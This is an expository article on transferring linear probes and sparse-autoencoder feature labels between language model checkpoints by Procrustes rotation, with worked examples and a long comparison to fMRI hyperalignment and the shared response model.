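# Carrying interpretability labels from one model checkpoint to the next by rotation, and what brain hyperalignment teaches about it

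## Labels, checkpoints and what a rotation can carry

Interpretability research on language models tries to explain in understandable terms what the numbers inside a model represent. Much of it produces tools fitted to one checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights: classifiers that read a property from the model's internal state, dictionaries that split that state into thousands of components, and a written label for each component. When developers train the model further and release a successor, the old tools may not work on it. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brains. One of their solutions is hyperalignment, which rotates different people's response patterns into a common space so that a classifier trained on some people works on others. The same approach for models is to find the rotation that turns the successor's internal coordinates into those of the original checkpoint,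 its parent, and then use the parent's tools on the successor.

### Activations, probes and dictionaries

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, a vector of d numbers. The activations discussed here come from the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs passed from layer to layer. The stream's width, d, is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

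A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from an activation. To train one, a researcher collects texts of two known kinds (harmful and harmless requests, say), records an activation y for each, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score y·w + b is high for one kind and low for the other. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), this takes a few hundred labelled examples. The usual measure of quality is AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so a probe with an AUC of 1 can still flag every input if its threshold is too low.

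Dictionaries answer a different need. A model encodes more features than it has dimensions, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so a single coordinate or neuron rarely stands for a single concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With activations as rows, it computes

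f = σ(yE + a), ŷ = fD + c.

The list f of feature strengths is the activation's code, ŷ is the reconstruction, and a and c are offsets. Column i of the encoder matrix E detects feature i, and row i of the decoder matrix D is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The GPT-2 dictionaries in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) hold about 32,000 features for a 768-dimensional stream, or about 43 per dimension.

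Explained variance (EV) measures how much of the activations a dictionary captures:

EV = 1 − (sum of squared errors of ŷ) / (sum of squared distances of y from its mean).

Perfect reconstruction gives 1. Predicting the average activation every time gives 0, and a dictionary that does worse than that has a negative EV.

A label is the human-readable description attached to a feature, such as "legal contracts" for feature 4,211. A person or another language model writes the label by looking at the texts on which the feature is most active and describing what they share. *FADE* (2025), a study of feature descriptions, estimates that finding such texts took 4,920 GPU hours in its experiments.

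All of this work applies to only one checkpoint. For each successor, Tsatsos notes, retraining a probe means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting again. Dictionaries take far more compute, because every training example requires a forward pass of the language model, and according to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) this data collection becomes the largest use of compute. A large developer can still train new dictionaries, as Google DeepMind (2025) did when it released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) lists SAEs for every layer and sublayer of five model sizes, and Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* is a separate release for the instruction-tuned version of one of them. But the old labels don't carry over to new dictionaries. A dictionary trained from scratch numbers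 its features afresh, so its feature 4,211 is unrelated to the old feature 4,211, and someone has to describe the features again.

### Three relations between two checkpoints

How much two checkpoints' coordinates differ depends on their ancestry.

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so the coordinates of its residual stream start with the same indices as the parent's, and further training mostly keeps them there. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) matched the coordinates of related models by correlating their activations. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and the mathematics model its developer trained from it, 96.2% of coordinates matched their own index. Between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, 100% did.

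A rotation can do harm in this situation. When Sweeney applied a dictionary for the Qwen base model unchanged to the mathematics model, the normalised reconstruction error was 0.673, and after a fitted rotation it rose to 1.115. Even with inherited coordinates, the direction that separates two kinds of text can turn while an axis still matches itself better than it matches any other. Tsatsos measured turns of 17 to 35 degrees in one such direction between base models and their successors.

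Two models trained from different random starts have no common ancestor, so there is no reason to expect them to use the same coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted rotations between nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small open model whose stream has d = 512 dimensions, and measured how far each rotation Q lies from the identity I, the rotation that changes nothing. The squared distance is 2d − 2 tr(Q), where the trace tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace near zero, which puts it about √(2 × 512) = 32.00 from the identity, and McCann's fitted rotations averaged 31.99.

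Checkpoints far apart in a single run fall between these cases. For one Pythia run at steps 3,000 and 143,000, McCann's fitted rotation lay 16.81 from the identity. By the formula just given, the average cosine between each axis and its rotated image is about 0.72, compared with about zero for unrelated runs. Much of the early coordinate system is preserved in the later checkpoint, but a tool that relies on it being unchanged will give wrong readings.

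One reason to expect the map between unrelated models to be a rotation is that transformers have an exact rotational symmetry. Multiplying every residual vector by the same orthogonal matrix leaves the output unchanged, provided the weights that read from and write to the residual stream are adjusted to match. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this symmetry to compress models. The normalisation step between layers divides a vector by its length, which a rotation preserves, so the symmetry holds once the step's per-coordinate scales have been absorbed into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the mean across coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the extra rewriting this requires. Every trained model therefore has infinitely many equivalents with the same behaviour but rotated internal vectors.

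*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that real models favour their coordinate axes, even though in theory the individual coordinates mean nothing. It provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which rescales each dimension separately during training. The symmetry also doesn't guarantee that a rotation will relate two separately trained models, because they compute different functions. Between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate pretraining runs, Sweeney's fitted rotation accounted for only 0.146 of the variance in held-out activations. Whether one rotation relates two given models therefore has to be measured for each pair.

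### The Procrustes fit

Fitting the rotation starts with running the same text through both models and recording one activation per token position at the same layer. Each model's mean activation is then subtracted from its activations. The successor's centred activations form the rows of X and the base model's form the rows of Y, so row k of both matrices belongs to the same token. The task is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖², where orthogonal means Q'Q = I (the prime denotes transpose) and Q may include a reflection. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Schönemann (1966) solved in *A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem*.

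The derivation is short, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) sets it out in this form. Expanding the square gives

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(Y'XQ),

because a rotation leaves the size of X alone. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q is the one that maximises tr(Y'XQ). Now take the singular value decomposition X'Y = USV', where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries s₁, s₂ and so on, none of them negative. Then

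tr(Y'XQ) = tr(VSU'Q) = tr(SZ), with Z = U'QV.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal itself, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The sum s₁Z₁₁ + s₂Z₂₂ + … is largest when every one of them equals 1, which makes Z the identity. Solving U'QV = I gives

Q = UV'.

Fitting the rotation requires no iterative training and no settings to tune. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes that the computing time grows with the cube of the width. That is still small next to the time needed to train a dictionary. After centring, n pairs can determine at most n − 1 directions, so a model 4,096 wide needs more than 4,096 token positions for the answer to be unique, and more in practice because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

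Squared error weights directions in proportion to how much the activations vary along them, so the fit may align the high-variance directions well but place a rare, faint feature badly. Because the identity is itself an orthogonal matrix, the best rotation aligns the two models at least as well as no rotation does on the activations used for fitting. Sweeney found worse reconstruction after rotation, presumably because the test text differed from the fitting text or because aligning activations closely is different from reconstructing them well through a dictionary. A fair test of a fitted rotation compares it with the unrotated tool on text that was not used in the fit.

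### Carrying a probe and a dictionary

Write μX and μY for the two mean activations. A successor activation x, moved into the base model's coordinates, becomes

(x − μX)Q + μY.

Folding this map into the old tools once is tidier than applying it to every new activation. For a probe, substituting the mapped activation into y·w + b and collecting terms gives a new weight vector Qw and a new offset. A dictionary's encoder can be adapted the same way, but the dictionary's output must then be mapped back into the successor's coordinates using Q', the inverse of Q.

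| Part | On the base model | On the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | w | Qw |
| Probe offset | b | b + (μY − μXQ)w |
| Encoder (columns detect) | E | QE |
| Encoder offset | a | a + (μY − μXQ)E |
| Decoder (rows write) | D | DQ' |
| Decoder offset | c | (c − μY)Q' + μX |
| Label | feature i | feature i |

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, derived the corresponding rules for affine maps, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate and shift. They had to train two maps, one in each direction, and add a penalty to keep them close to inverses of each other. With a rotation, the return map is the inverse rotation, so it doesn't have to be trained.

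If the successor is a rotated and shifted copy of the base model, putting x = (y − μY)Q' + μX into the new encoder gives exactly yE + a, which is what the old encoder computed for the same token. σ therefore switches off the same features, and the code f does not change. Sweeney proves that the codes and the reconstruction loss also stay the same under signed permutations, which are rotations that only reorder coordinates and flip their signs.

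A rotation also preserves the angles between features. For any two directions u and v, the dot product after rotation is (Qu)'(Qv) = u'Q'Qv = u'v, so near-duplicate features remain near-duplicates and features at right angles remain so. An unconstrained linear map does not guarantee this, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out in comparing the two kinds of map.

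A real successor checkpoint is not an exact copy of its base. If the mapped activation misses the base activation by a vector e, the input to feature i shifts by the dot product of e with that feature's encoder column. This shift has little effect on features far above or below their threshold, but it can switch a feature on or off if its input is close to the threshold.

Many probes first standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as Tsatsos does. Scaling each coordinate before rotating gives a different result from scaling after, so one has to absorb the scaling into w and b before multiplying by Q.

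Feature i's label is copied unchanged from the base model to the successor, because the rotation changes the feature's detecting and writing directions but not its number. On the successor, the label is a hypothesis about which texts will activate the feature, and one can check it by reading the texts that do. If the model first learned a concept during fine-tuning, the old dictionary has no entry for it, and rotating the dictionary can't add one.

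### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a base model's activations have two coordinates. Two positive examples have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3), and two negative examples have activations (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The probe w = (1, 0) with offset 0 uses only the first coordinate and classifies all four correctly. The successor is the same model with every activation rotated anticlockwise by 30 degrees.

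| Class | Base activation | Successor activation | Score with old probe w | Score with Qw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (1, 3) | (−0.63, 3.10) | −0.63 | 1 |
| positive | (1, −3) | (2.37, −2.10) | 2.37 | 1 |
| negative | (−1, 3) | (−2.37, 2.10) | −2.37 | −1 |
| negative | (−1, −3) | (0.63, −3.10) | 0.63 | −1 |

The old probe now gets two of the four wrong, and its AUC drops from 1 to 0.75. To repair it, form X'Y from the two columns of activations. Its rows are (3.46, −18.0) and (2.0, 31.2), its singular values are 36 and 4, and UV' comes out as

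Q = [0.866, −0.5; 0.5, 0.866],

with a semicolon between the rows. This matrix turns row vectors back by 30 degrees. The corrected probe is Qw = (0.866, 0.5), and for the first input it gives −0.63 × 0.866 + 3.10 × 0.5 = 1, as it did on the base model.

The same figures show what happens to a label if w is instead an encoder column and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. On the base model, the feature's strengths are 1, 1, 0 and 0. On the successor, without correction, they are 0, 2.37, 0 and 0.63, so the feature misses the first input, which fits its label, and fires on the fourth, which does not. Replacing w with Qw restores the strengths to 1, 1, 0 and 0.

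The 30-degree rotation damages the probe's scores here because the inputs have a large spread in the second coordinate, which affects the score once the axes have turned. Had the inputs been at (±1, ±1), the same rotation would have left every uncorrected score on the correct side of zero, at 0.37 and 1.37 for the positives and −1.37 and −0.37 for the negatives. The size of a rotation alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a tool still works.

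If the successor shifts every activation by (3, 0) as well as turning it, each of the old probe's scores rises by 3. The first input's score becomes −0.63 + 3 = 2.37, the others become 5.37, 0.63 and 3.63, and the probe flags all four inputs.

Rotating the probe without correcting the means gives scores of 3.60, 3.60, 1.60 and 1.60. The ranking is perfect again, so AUC is back at 1, but the probe still flags all four inputs, an error that AUC alone would not reveal. The offset rule corrects this. With μY = (0, 0) and μX = (3, 0), the new offset is −(3 × 0.866) = −2.60, and the scores return to 1, 1, −1 and −1.

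### No labels is a weaker condition than no pairs

The fit used no labels, so no one had to say which texts were harmful or what any feature meant, but it depended on row k of X and row k of Y coming from the same token. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a survey covering both brains and models, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) call data paired when both systems receive the same set of stimuli. They note that methods for bringing two systems into a shared space may or may not have such data.

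A method described as "label-free" can still need paired data. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses the term for a repair that fits a map between a model's activations before and after an update. The activations have no annotations, but they are paired, and when Duan shuffled the pairs as a control, the repaired probes did worse than the unrepaired ones. This is expected mathematically, because each entry of X'Y is a sum of products over matched tokens. If the tokens are mismatched, the products tend to cancel, since X and Y both have mean zero. The decomposition is then applied to noise and produces an arbitrary rotation.

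Matched pairs are easy to collect for two checkpoints, because anyone who holds both sets of weights can run the same text through both models. The main precaution is to give the two models identical tokens. For this reason, Tsatsos fed prompts as raw text, without the usual chat formatting. All the models in each family also shared a tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens. Duan likewise assumed that the architecture and tokeniser were unchanged.

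Sometimes pairs are harder to get. A developer that has retired the old model but stored its activations can restore the pairs by running the successor on the same texts, but only if the archive includes those texts. Privacy can also be an obstacle. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient records cannot share those records with an outside researcher, and pairs built from public text may provide little information about the directions that matter for medical notes.

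A changed tokeniser breaks matching by position, because the twelfth token in one model may start in the middle of a word that the other model treats as one token. One can still pair whole prompts, for instance by averaging each model's activations over the prompt, but each prompt then gives one pair instead of hundreds, so the fit needs correspondingly more text. If even prompts can't be paired, the two sets of vectors have no known matches, and finding a rotation between them is much harder.

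## Hyperalignment: matching brains through a shared film

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity by measuring changes in blood oxygen in a grid of small cubes called voxels. The readings from all the voxels in a region at one moment form a vector. Researchers train classifiers on these vectors to find out what the region encodes, much as they train probes to read properties from a model's activations. A classifier trained on one person's vectors usually does much worse on another person's.

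Part of the reason is that brains differ in shape. Software can correct for this by warping each scan to fit a standard atlas, a step called anatomical alignment. This lines up the large features, so the patch of cortex that responds most to faces ends up in roughly the same place in everyone. Finer distinctions, such as those between animal species, depend on patterns that vary from voxel to voxel, and these patterns differ between people even after the warp. Researchers generally built a new classifier for every brain when Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) introduced hyperalignment in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*.

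Haxby and colleagues reasoned that two people watching the same film take in similar visual information, so their response vectors should trace similar paths over time, but in different coordinate systems. A rotation can correct this mismatch by mixing the voxels into new coordinates, which warping can't do because it only moves voxels around and keeps neighbours together.

Hyperalignment depends on the distances between patterns being similar across people. If two people's patterns for the same stimuli had exactly the same pairwise distances, a rotation and a shift would map one set of patterns exactly onto the other. Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2026), in *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, compared these distances across 414 people. In higher-order cortex, the distances converged even though the spatial layout of the responses varied substantially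 between people.

### From 21 voxel spaces to one

In the 2011 study, 21 people watched all of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner that recorded a brain image every three seconds, or 2,205 images per person. The analysis covered the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that responds to complex visual stimuli such as faces and houses. From each hemisphere, Haxby and colleagues kept the 500 voxels whose responses to the film correlated most strongly between subjects. Other numbers of voxels gave similar accuracies.

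Each subject therefore has one matrix per hemisphere, with 2,205 rows for the moments of the film and 500 columns for the voxels. The fitting procedure repeats the Procrustes fit described in the previous section:

1. Choose one subject arbitrarily and use that person's matrix as the reference.
2. Rotate a second subject's matrix to match the reference, and average the two to get a new reference. Rotate a third subject to match that, average again, and continue through all 21.
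3. Rotate every subject to match the reference that results, and average all 21 rotated matrices to get the final reference.
4. Fit each subject's original matrix to the final reference. The orthogonal matrix from this last fit is that person's set of hyperalignment parameters.

The third step gives every subject equal weight, which corrects an imbalance in the second. Each update in the second step averages the running reference with one new subject, so the last subject accounts for half of the result and the one before it for a quarter.

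Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, a review of the method by its developers, write the goal as a single formula. If Bᵢ is subject i's data matrix and Rᵢ that subject's rotation, the aim is to minimise

Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖, where M is the mean of all the BᵢRᵢ.

With M held fixed, each Rᵢ has the closed-form solution UV' from the previous section. The 2011 study left out the correction for means because it had already standardised every voxel.

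The film needs no annotation, but every fit relies on row 900 of one matrix and row 900 of another coming from the same moment in the film. The 2011 paper calls the rows "labeled vectors", where the label is only the time point. The method's success is therefore no evidence that one could find the rotation from people who had watched different films. A later variant, connectivity hyperalignment, replaces the moments of the film with each location's connections to the rest of the brain.

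After the rotations, Haxby and colleagues averaged the film data over subjects and joined the two hemispheres into a space of 1,000 dimensions. They then ran a principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular axes and orders them by how much of the variance each explains, and kept the first 35. Classification accuracy was still rising at 20 axes, and at 35 it was about as good as with all 1,000. In the shared response model, a later method, researchers instead choose a small number of dimensions before fitting.

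The number 35 is specific to this film and these tests. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) used a much larger dataset, with each participant viewing about 10,000 photographs. After aligning participants by rotation, they found shared signal over far more dimensions, with no cutoff. They conclude that estimates of visual cortex's dimensionality probably reflect the size of the dataset, such as the number of stimuli or recording channels. Reducing the data to 35 dimensions discards some real information, though too little to affect the tests in the 2011 study.

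### Reading one brain with other people's classifiers

The main measure is between-subject classification, in which a classifier trained on other people's data has to identify what a new person was seeing. Haxby and colleagues ran three such tests.

In the first test, the classifier had to recognise 18-second segments of the film. It compared one subject's response to a segment with the other subjects' average responses, and an answer counted as correct only if the right segment matched better than any of more than 1,000 others. The second test used a separate experiment, in which ten of the subjects looked at still pictures of male faces, female faces, monkey faces, dog faces, shoes, chairs and houses. In the third, the other eleven looked at still pictures of ladybugs, luna moths, two kinds of bird and two kinds of primate.

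| Test | Chance | Other people's data, anatomical alignment | Other people's data, hyperaligned | Hyperaligned, 35 dimensions | Subject's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | 68.3% | not possible |
| Seven face and object categories | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 67.6% | 68.9% |

The film test has no figure for the subject's own data because each person saw each scene only once, which left no second viewing to train on.

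The two picture experiments matter more to anyone hoping to reuse a tool. Haxby and colleagues fitted the rotations on the film alone and applied them unchanged to recordings from a different experiment and task. The classifiers did about as well as ones trained on the subject's own responses to the pictures, and they made similar mistakes. The rotation had therefore aligned much more than responses to particular scenes.

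Haxby and colleagues tested whether accuracy depended on the film showing some of the same things as the pictures. They refitted the 35-dimensional model without any scene that showed a monkey, dog, insect or bird, and without the 30 seconds after each one. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 64.8% to 65.0% for faces and objects and from 67.6% to 67.1% for animals.

The between-subject classifiers matched within-subject accuracy, but they had much more training data. For faces and objects, the between-subject classifier learned from 441 response patterns from nine people, and the within-subject classifier from 49 patterns from one. For animals, the numbers were 540 and 54. Other people's data can thus replace a person's own when there is nine or ten times as much of it, but this doesn't establish whether a single pattern from someone else is as useful as one of the person's own. Haxby and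 colleagues acknowledge that more data would improve within-subject classification too.

### Why the rotation needs fresh test data

For the film test, Haxby and colleagues chose the voxels and fitted the rotations on one half of the film, then classified segments from the other half. If they had used the same half for both steps, the result would have shown very little.

A rotation in 500 dimensions has 124,750 free parameters, so it can fit a lot of noise. Suppose two subjects' matrices contain only independent random numbers, and each has d columns and n rows, with n several times larger than d. The best rotation still produces a correlation between them of about 0.85√(d/n) on the data used to fit it, which is about 0.4 for 500 voxels and 2,205 time points. Segments that don't correspond would have correlations close to zero, so a classifier tested on the same data would identify nearly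 every segment of the film, even though the recordings contain no signal. On new noise, the same rotation would give a correlation of zero and the classifier would perform at chance.

Gauthaman and colleagues designed their measurements to address this problem. An ordinary decomposition of the shared variance between two subjects can't return a negative value, so noise always adds to the total. They fitted the rotation on one set of images and measured shared variance on another, where noise is as likely to subtract as to add. When they shuffled the test images 5,000 times, the results averaged zero, and the real signal was roughly ten times larger than the upper limits of the shuffled results.

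Other studies similarly hold back part of a recording for testing. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes fitting on three runs of a nature documentary and testing on the fourth. The *Hyperalignment Tutorial*, a worked example with three subjects, fits on one run of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and tests on another. With only 336 time points of fitting data, hyperalignment raises accuracy in identifying film segments to 69.6%, from 59.5% with anatomical alignment. This gain is smaller than in the 2011 study.

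### Maps fitted on too narrow a set of stimuli

The procedure also works without a film. Haxby and colleagues fitted rotations within each picture experiment, using all runs but one, and tested them on the remaining run. Accuracy for faces and objects was 62.9%, compared with 63.9% for the film-based rotations. For animals it was 76.2%, clearly better than the 68.0% for the film-based rotations, presumably because the animal pictures sampled the relevant responses more thoroughly.

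The same rotations did poorly on the film. In ten people, rotations fitted on faces and objects identified 17.6% of film segments, compared with 65.8% for rotations fitted on the film. In the other eleven, rotations fitted on animals identified 28.3%, compared with 74.9% for film-based rotations. Averaged over all 21 people, the picture-based rotations identified about 23%, less than the 32.0% for anatomical alignment alone.

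The mathematics of the Procrustes fit suggests why fitting on a narrow set of stimuli can align brains worse than anatomy alone. If the stimuli never drive responses along some direction consistently, the entries for that direction in X'Y, the matrix that determines the rotation, contain only noise. The solution UV' is orthogonal, so it must still map that direction somewhere, and the noise determines where. Anatomical alignment had put such directions roughly in place, and the rotation scrambles them. A test that uses the same kinds of stimuli as the fit won't reveal the damage.

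The ProMises model, a newer method that adds anatomical information to the Procrustes fit, has a similar weakness for a different reason. In *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding*, Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026) fitted several alignment methods on 40 response maps from four sets of tasks, then tested how well they aligned 16 maps from a mathematics and language task. ProMises did worse than plain anatomical alignment for every pair of subjects. Barbarant and colleagues attribute this to its map being limited to combinations of the patterns in its fitting data, so it loses information about any other patterns. A full rotation keeps the unsampled directions but may point them the wrong way.

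A further analysis in the 2011 paper suggests that the pictures covered only a small part of the space. Haxby and colleagues kept the film-based rotations but picked out the axes that mattered most for each picture experiment. Twelve axes were enough for the best accuracy on faces and objects, 67.7%. The top axes from that experiment gave only 55.0% accuracy on animals and 50.1% on film segments.

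For fitting the maps, the film had the advantages of being long and producing more distinctive responses. The best accuracy required about 85 minutes of it. With chance at 14% in both cases, a classifier identified single time points from the film 74.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the face and object experiment. Extra length alone would probably not have made the picture-based maps as good, since repeating seven categories doesn't add new directions.

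To fit a map between two model checkpoints, a developer runs the same text through both, and this text plays the role of the film. If it consists only of polite chat requests, the developer can't tell from a good fit on more chat requests whether a feature for computer code or medical notes has been mapped correctly. A developer who needs the map for one narrow purpose might, as with the animals, do better with text chosen for that purpose.

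### Directions carry over, and single voxels do not

Each axis of the common space is a weighted sum of many voxels, with different weights in each person. The axes are also arbitrary. Applying the same further rotation to every subject's aligned data leaves the distances between subjects unchanged, so the fit is equally good. The fit therefore cannot show that a particular voxel in one brain corresponds to a particular voxel in another. In their 2020 review, Haxby and colleagues go further and argue that the response profile of a single voxel is secondary, and that what brains share is the arrangement of whole patterns relative to one another.

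A direction in the common space can still have a meaning that carries over from one subject to another. Haxby and colleagues showed this in 2011 with the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds more to faces than to objects. For each subject, they moved the other subjects' responses to pictures of faces and objects into the common space, then used the inverse of the subject's own rotation to move them into that subject's voxels. The face area they predicted closely matched the one they found from the subject's own responses.

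This is the closest the brain studies come to carrying a label. The description "responds to faces" came from other people's brains, and the film-based rotation determined where it belonged in the new brain. The 2011 paper illustrates the match with two subjects. In later work described in the 2020 review, the local correlation between the predicted face map and the person's own exceeded 0.80 in several areas towards the back of the brain.

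A familiar label may describe only a small part of what a brain region does. During the film, most of the shared signal lay along directions that have no simple name. The direction that separates faces from objects accounted for 7% of the variance in responses, compared with 22% for the first principal component and 58% for all 35 dimensions together.

Rotation also cannot separate two stimuli if one person's brain responds identically to both, however much data is used to fit it. The 2020 review reports that people still differed after hyperalignment, and that in 82% of the cortical patches tested, the remaining differences were more consistent across datasets than the differences before alignment. At least some of the remaining differences between people are therefore real. The review also found that allowing a little stretching improved classification, while a method not constrained to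 be close to a rotation did worse than rotation. Rotation seems to be a good approximation of the relation between two brains, but probably not an exact description.

### Covering the whole cortex with local rotations

The 2011 method handled one region. Extending it to the whole cortex with a single large rotation creates two problems. First, the film provides too little data. A typical map of the cortical surface has about 59,000 points, or vertices, so the rotation would have about 3.5 billion entries, but the film's 2,205 time points can fix at most 2,204 directions. Second, the fit could match a visual area in one person with a mixture that included frontal areas in another, if their activity happened to rise and fall together.

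Guntupalli and colleagues solved this in 2016 with searchlights, small overlapping patches of cortex. After anatomical alignment, the method centres a patch on each vertex, fits rotations within it by the procedure above, and adds the local matrices into one large matrix per subject. An entry in that matrix is zero unless its two vertices share a patch, so information can move only a short distance. *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* used a radius of 10 mm, which required 59,412 local fits per subject.

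The combined matrix is no longer a rotation. For example, averaging a 30-degree clockwise rotation with a 30-degree anticlockwise one gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 87% of its length without turning it. The rotations for neighbouring patches usually differ by less than this, and the 2020 review describes the combined matrix as mostly orthogonal within a small area but not across the whole cortex. The transpose, which reverses a rotation exactly, reverses the combined matrix only approximately.

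Searchlights can also make the distances between one subject's patterns more like another's, which a rotation within a fixed region can't do. They bring in signal from just outside an area's anatomical position and move other signal out. The review reports that the correlation between subjects' distances rose by 46% to 75% across studies, and that Guntupalli and colleagues nearly doubled the correlation between subjects' responses over time. In another dataset, the average accuracy in classifying film segments rose from 1.0% to 13.7%. Both are far below the 70.6% of the 2011 study because each classifier used data from only a small piece of cortex.

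Researchers now routinely use such maps to prepare data from unrelated experiments. *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation* applied searchlight maps fitted on a nature documentary to a separate experiment on attention. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* did the same with maps fitted on about an hour of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, using a variant that combines responses and connectivity.

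Researchers agree less on how to divide up the cortex. A larger searchlight can correct larger differences between people but blurs the location of the signal. According to the 2020 review, no one has systematically studied the best size. Researchers can also cut the cortex into pieces that don't overlap and fit one rotation in each. The review describes this as too restrictive, because the patterns that matter often cross the boundaries between areas. But Barbarant and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison, *An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding*, in which non-overlapping pieces gave better decoding than searchlights. The comparison covered five methods and four datasets. Alignment by function generally improved accuracy, and the best method depended on the use.

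Barbarant and colleagues also tested directly whether locality helps. Their method matches vertices by both how similar their responses are and how close their positions are, and one setting controls the balance. Subjects' responses correlated best at intermediate settings, which use both kinds of information. A residual stream has no spatial layout equivalent to anatomy, so a map between two models has to rely on the activations alone.

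## The shared response model: keeping only what brains have in common

A full rotation carries over all of a person's brain activity, including noise and responses unique to that person. *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2015) proposes keeping only k dimensions, far fewer than the number of voxels, chosen to capture what the subjects have in common. Researchers can separately study the activity left over in each person.

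### The model and how to fit it

Let Xᵢ be subject i's data, with one row per moment of the film, one column per voxel and the means subtracted. The model is

Xᵢ = SWᵢ' + Eᵢ, with Wᵢ'Wᵢ = I.

S is the shared response (not the matrix of singular values that had this letter in the Procrustes fit). It has one row per moment and k columns, and it is the same for everyone. Wᵢ belongs to one subject. Each of its k columns is a map of that person's voxels, showing how strongly each takes part in one shared dimension. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Eᵢ is the remainder. Fitting means minimising the total squared remainder,

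Σᵢ ‖Xᵢ − SWᵢ'‖².

No formula gives S and all the Wᵢ at once, but each is easy to find when the other is fixed:

1. Start from any matrices Wᵢ with orthonormal columns.
2. Hold them fixed and set S to the average of XᵢWᵢ over the subjects.
3. Hold S fixed and solve a separate Procrustes problem for each subject. The answer is Wᵢ = UV', where U and V come from the singular value decomposition of Xᵢ'S.
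4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

The procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so the starting point matters.

If k equals the number of voxels, each Wᵢ is a full rotation and the solution is the same as hyperalignment's. Hyperalignment's own formula can also be used with only k columns in each rotation, but it measures the error in the common space, as ‖XᵢWᵢ − S‖², instead of in the voxels. When both squares are multiplied out, the only difference is that the shared response model has ‖Xᵢ‖², which is fixed by the data, where hyperalignment's formula has ‖XᵢWᵢ‖². The error in hyperalignment's formula can therefore be reduced by choosing and matching directions in which the brain is hardly active. Chen and colleagues saw this effect in recordings from *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, where accuracy in classifying pictures fell as the fit improved by this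 measure.

As with hyperalignment, the axes of the common space are arbitrary, so researchers have to rotate two separately fitted models into alignment before comparing them. In *FastSRM*, Richard and Thirion (2023) fixed the axes by requiring the shared dimensions to be uncorrelated and to have different variances. They split 16 people who had watched an episode of *Sherlock* into two groups, fitted a model to each group and matched the dimensions of the two models. The matched dimensions agreed better between groups with the requirement than without it.

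### Two subjects, three voxels and one shared dimension

Suppose two people watch four moments of a film, and a scanner records three voxels in each.

| Moment | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Shared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4, 1) | (1, 3, 4) | 5 |
| 2 | (−3, −4, 1) | (−1, −3, −4) | −5 |
| 3 | (3, 4, −1) | (−1, 3, 4) | 5 |
| 4 | (−3, −4, −1) | (1, −3, −4) | −5 |

The fit should find the last column. W₁ and W₂ both start as (1, 0, 0), which picks out the first voxel. Averaging the two first-voxel readings gives S = (2, −2, 1, −1). With only one dimension, the Procrustes step simply divides Xᵢ'S by its length. X₁'S is (18, 24, 0), which becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), and X₂'S is (2, 18, 24), which becomes about (0.07, 0.60, 0.80). Further rounds bring W₂ to (0, 0.6, 0.8) and S to (5, −5, 5, −5).

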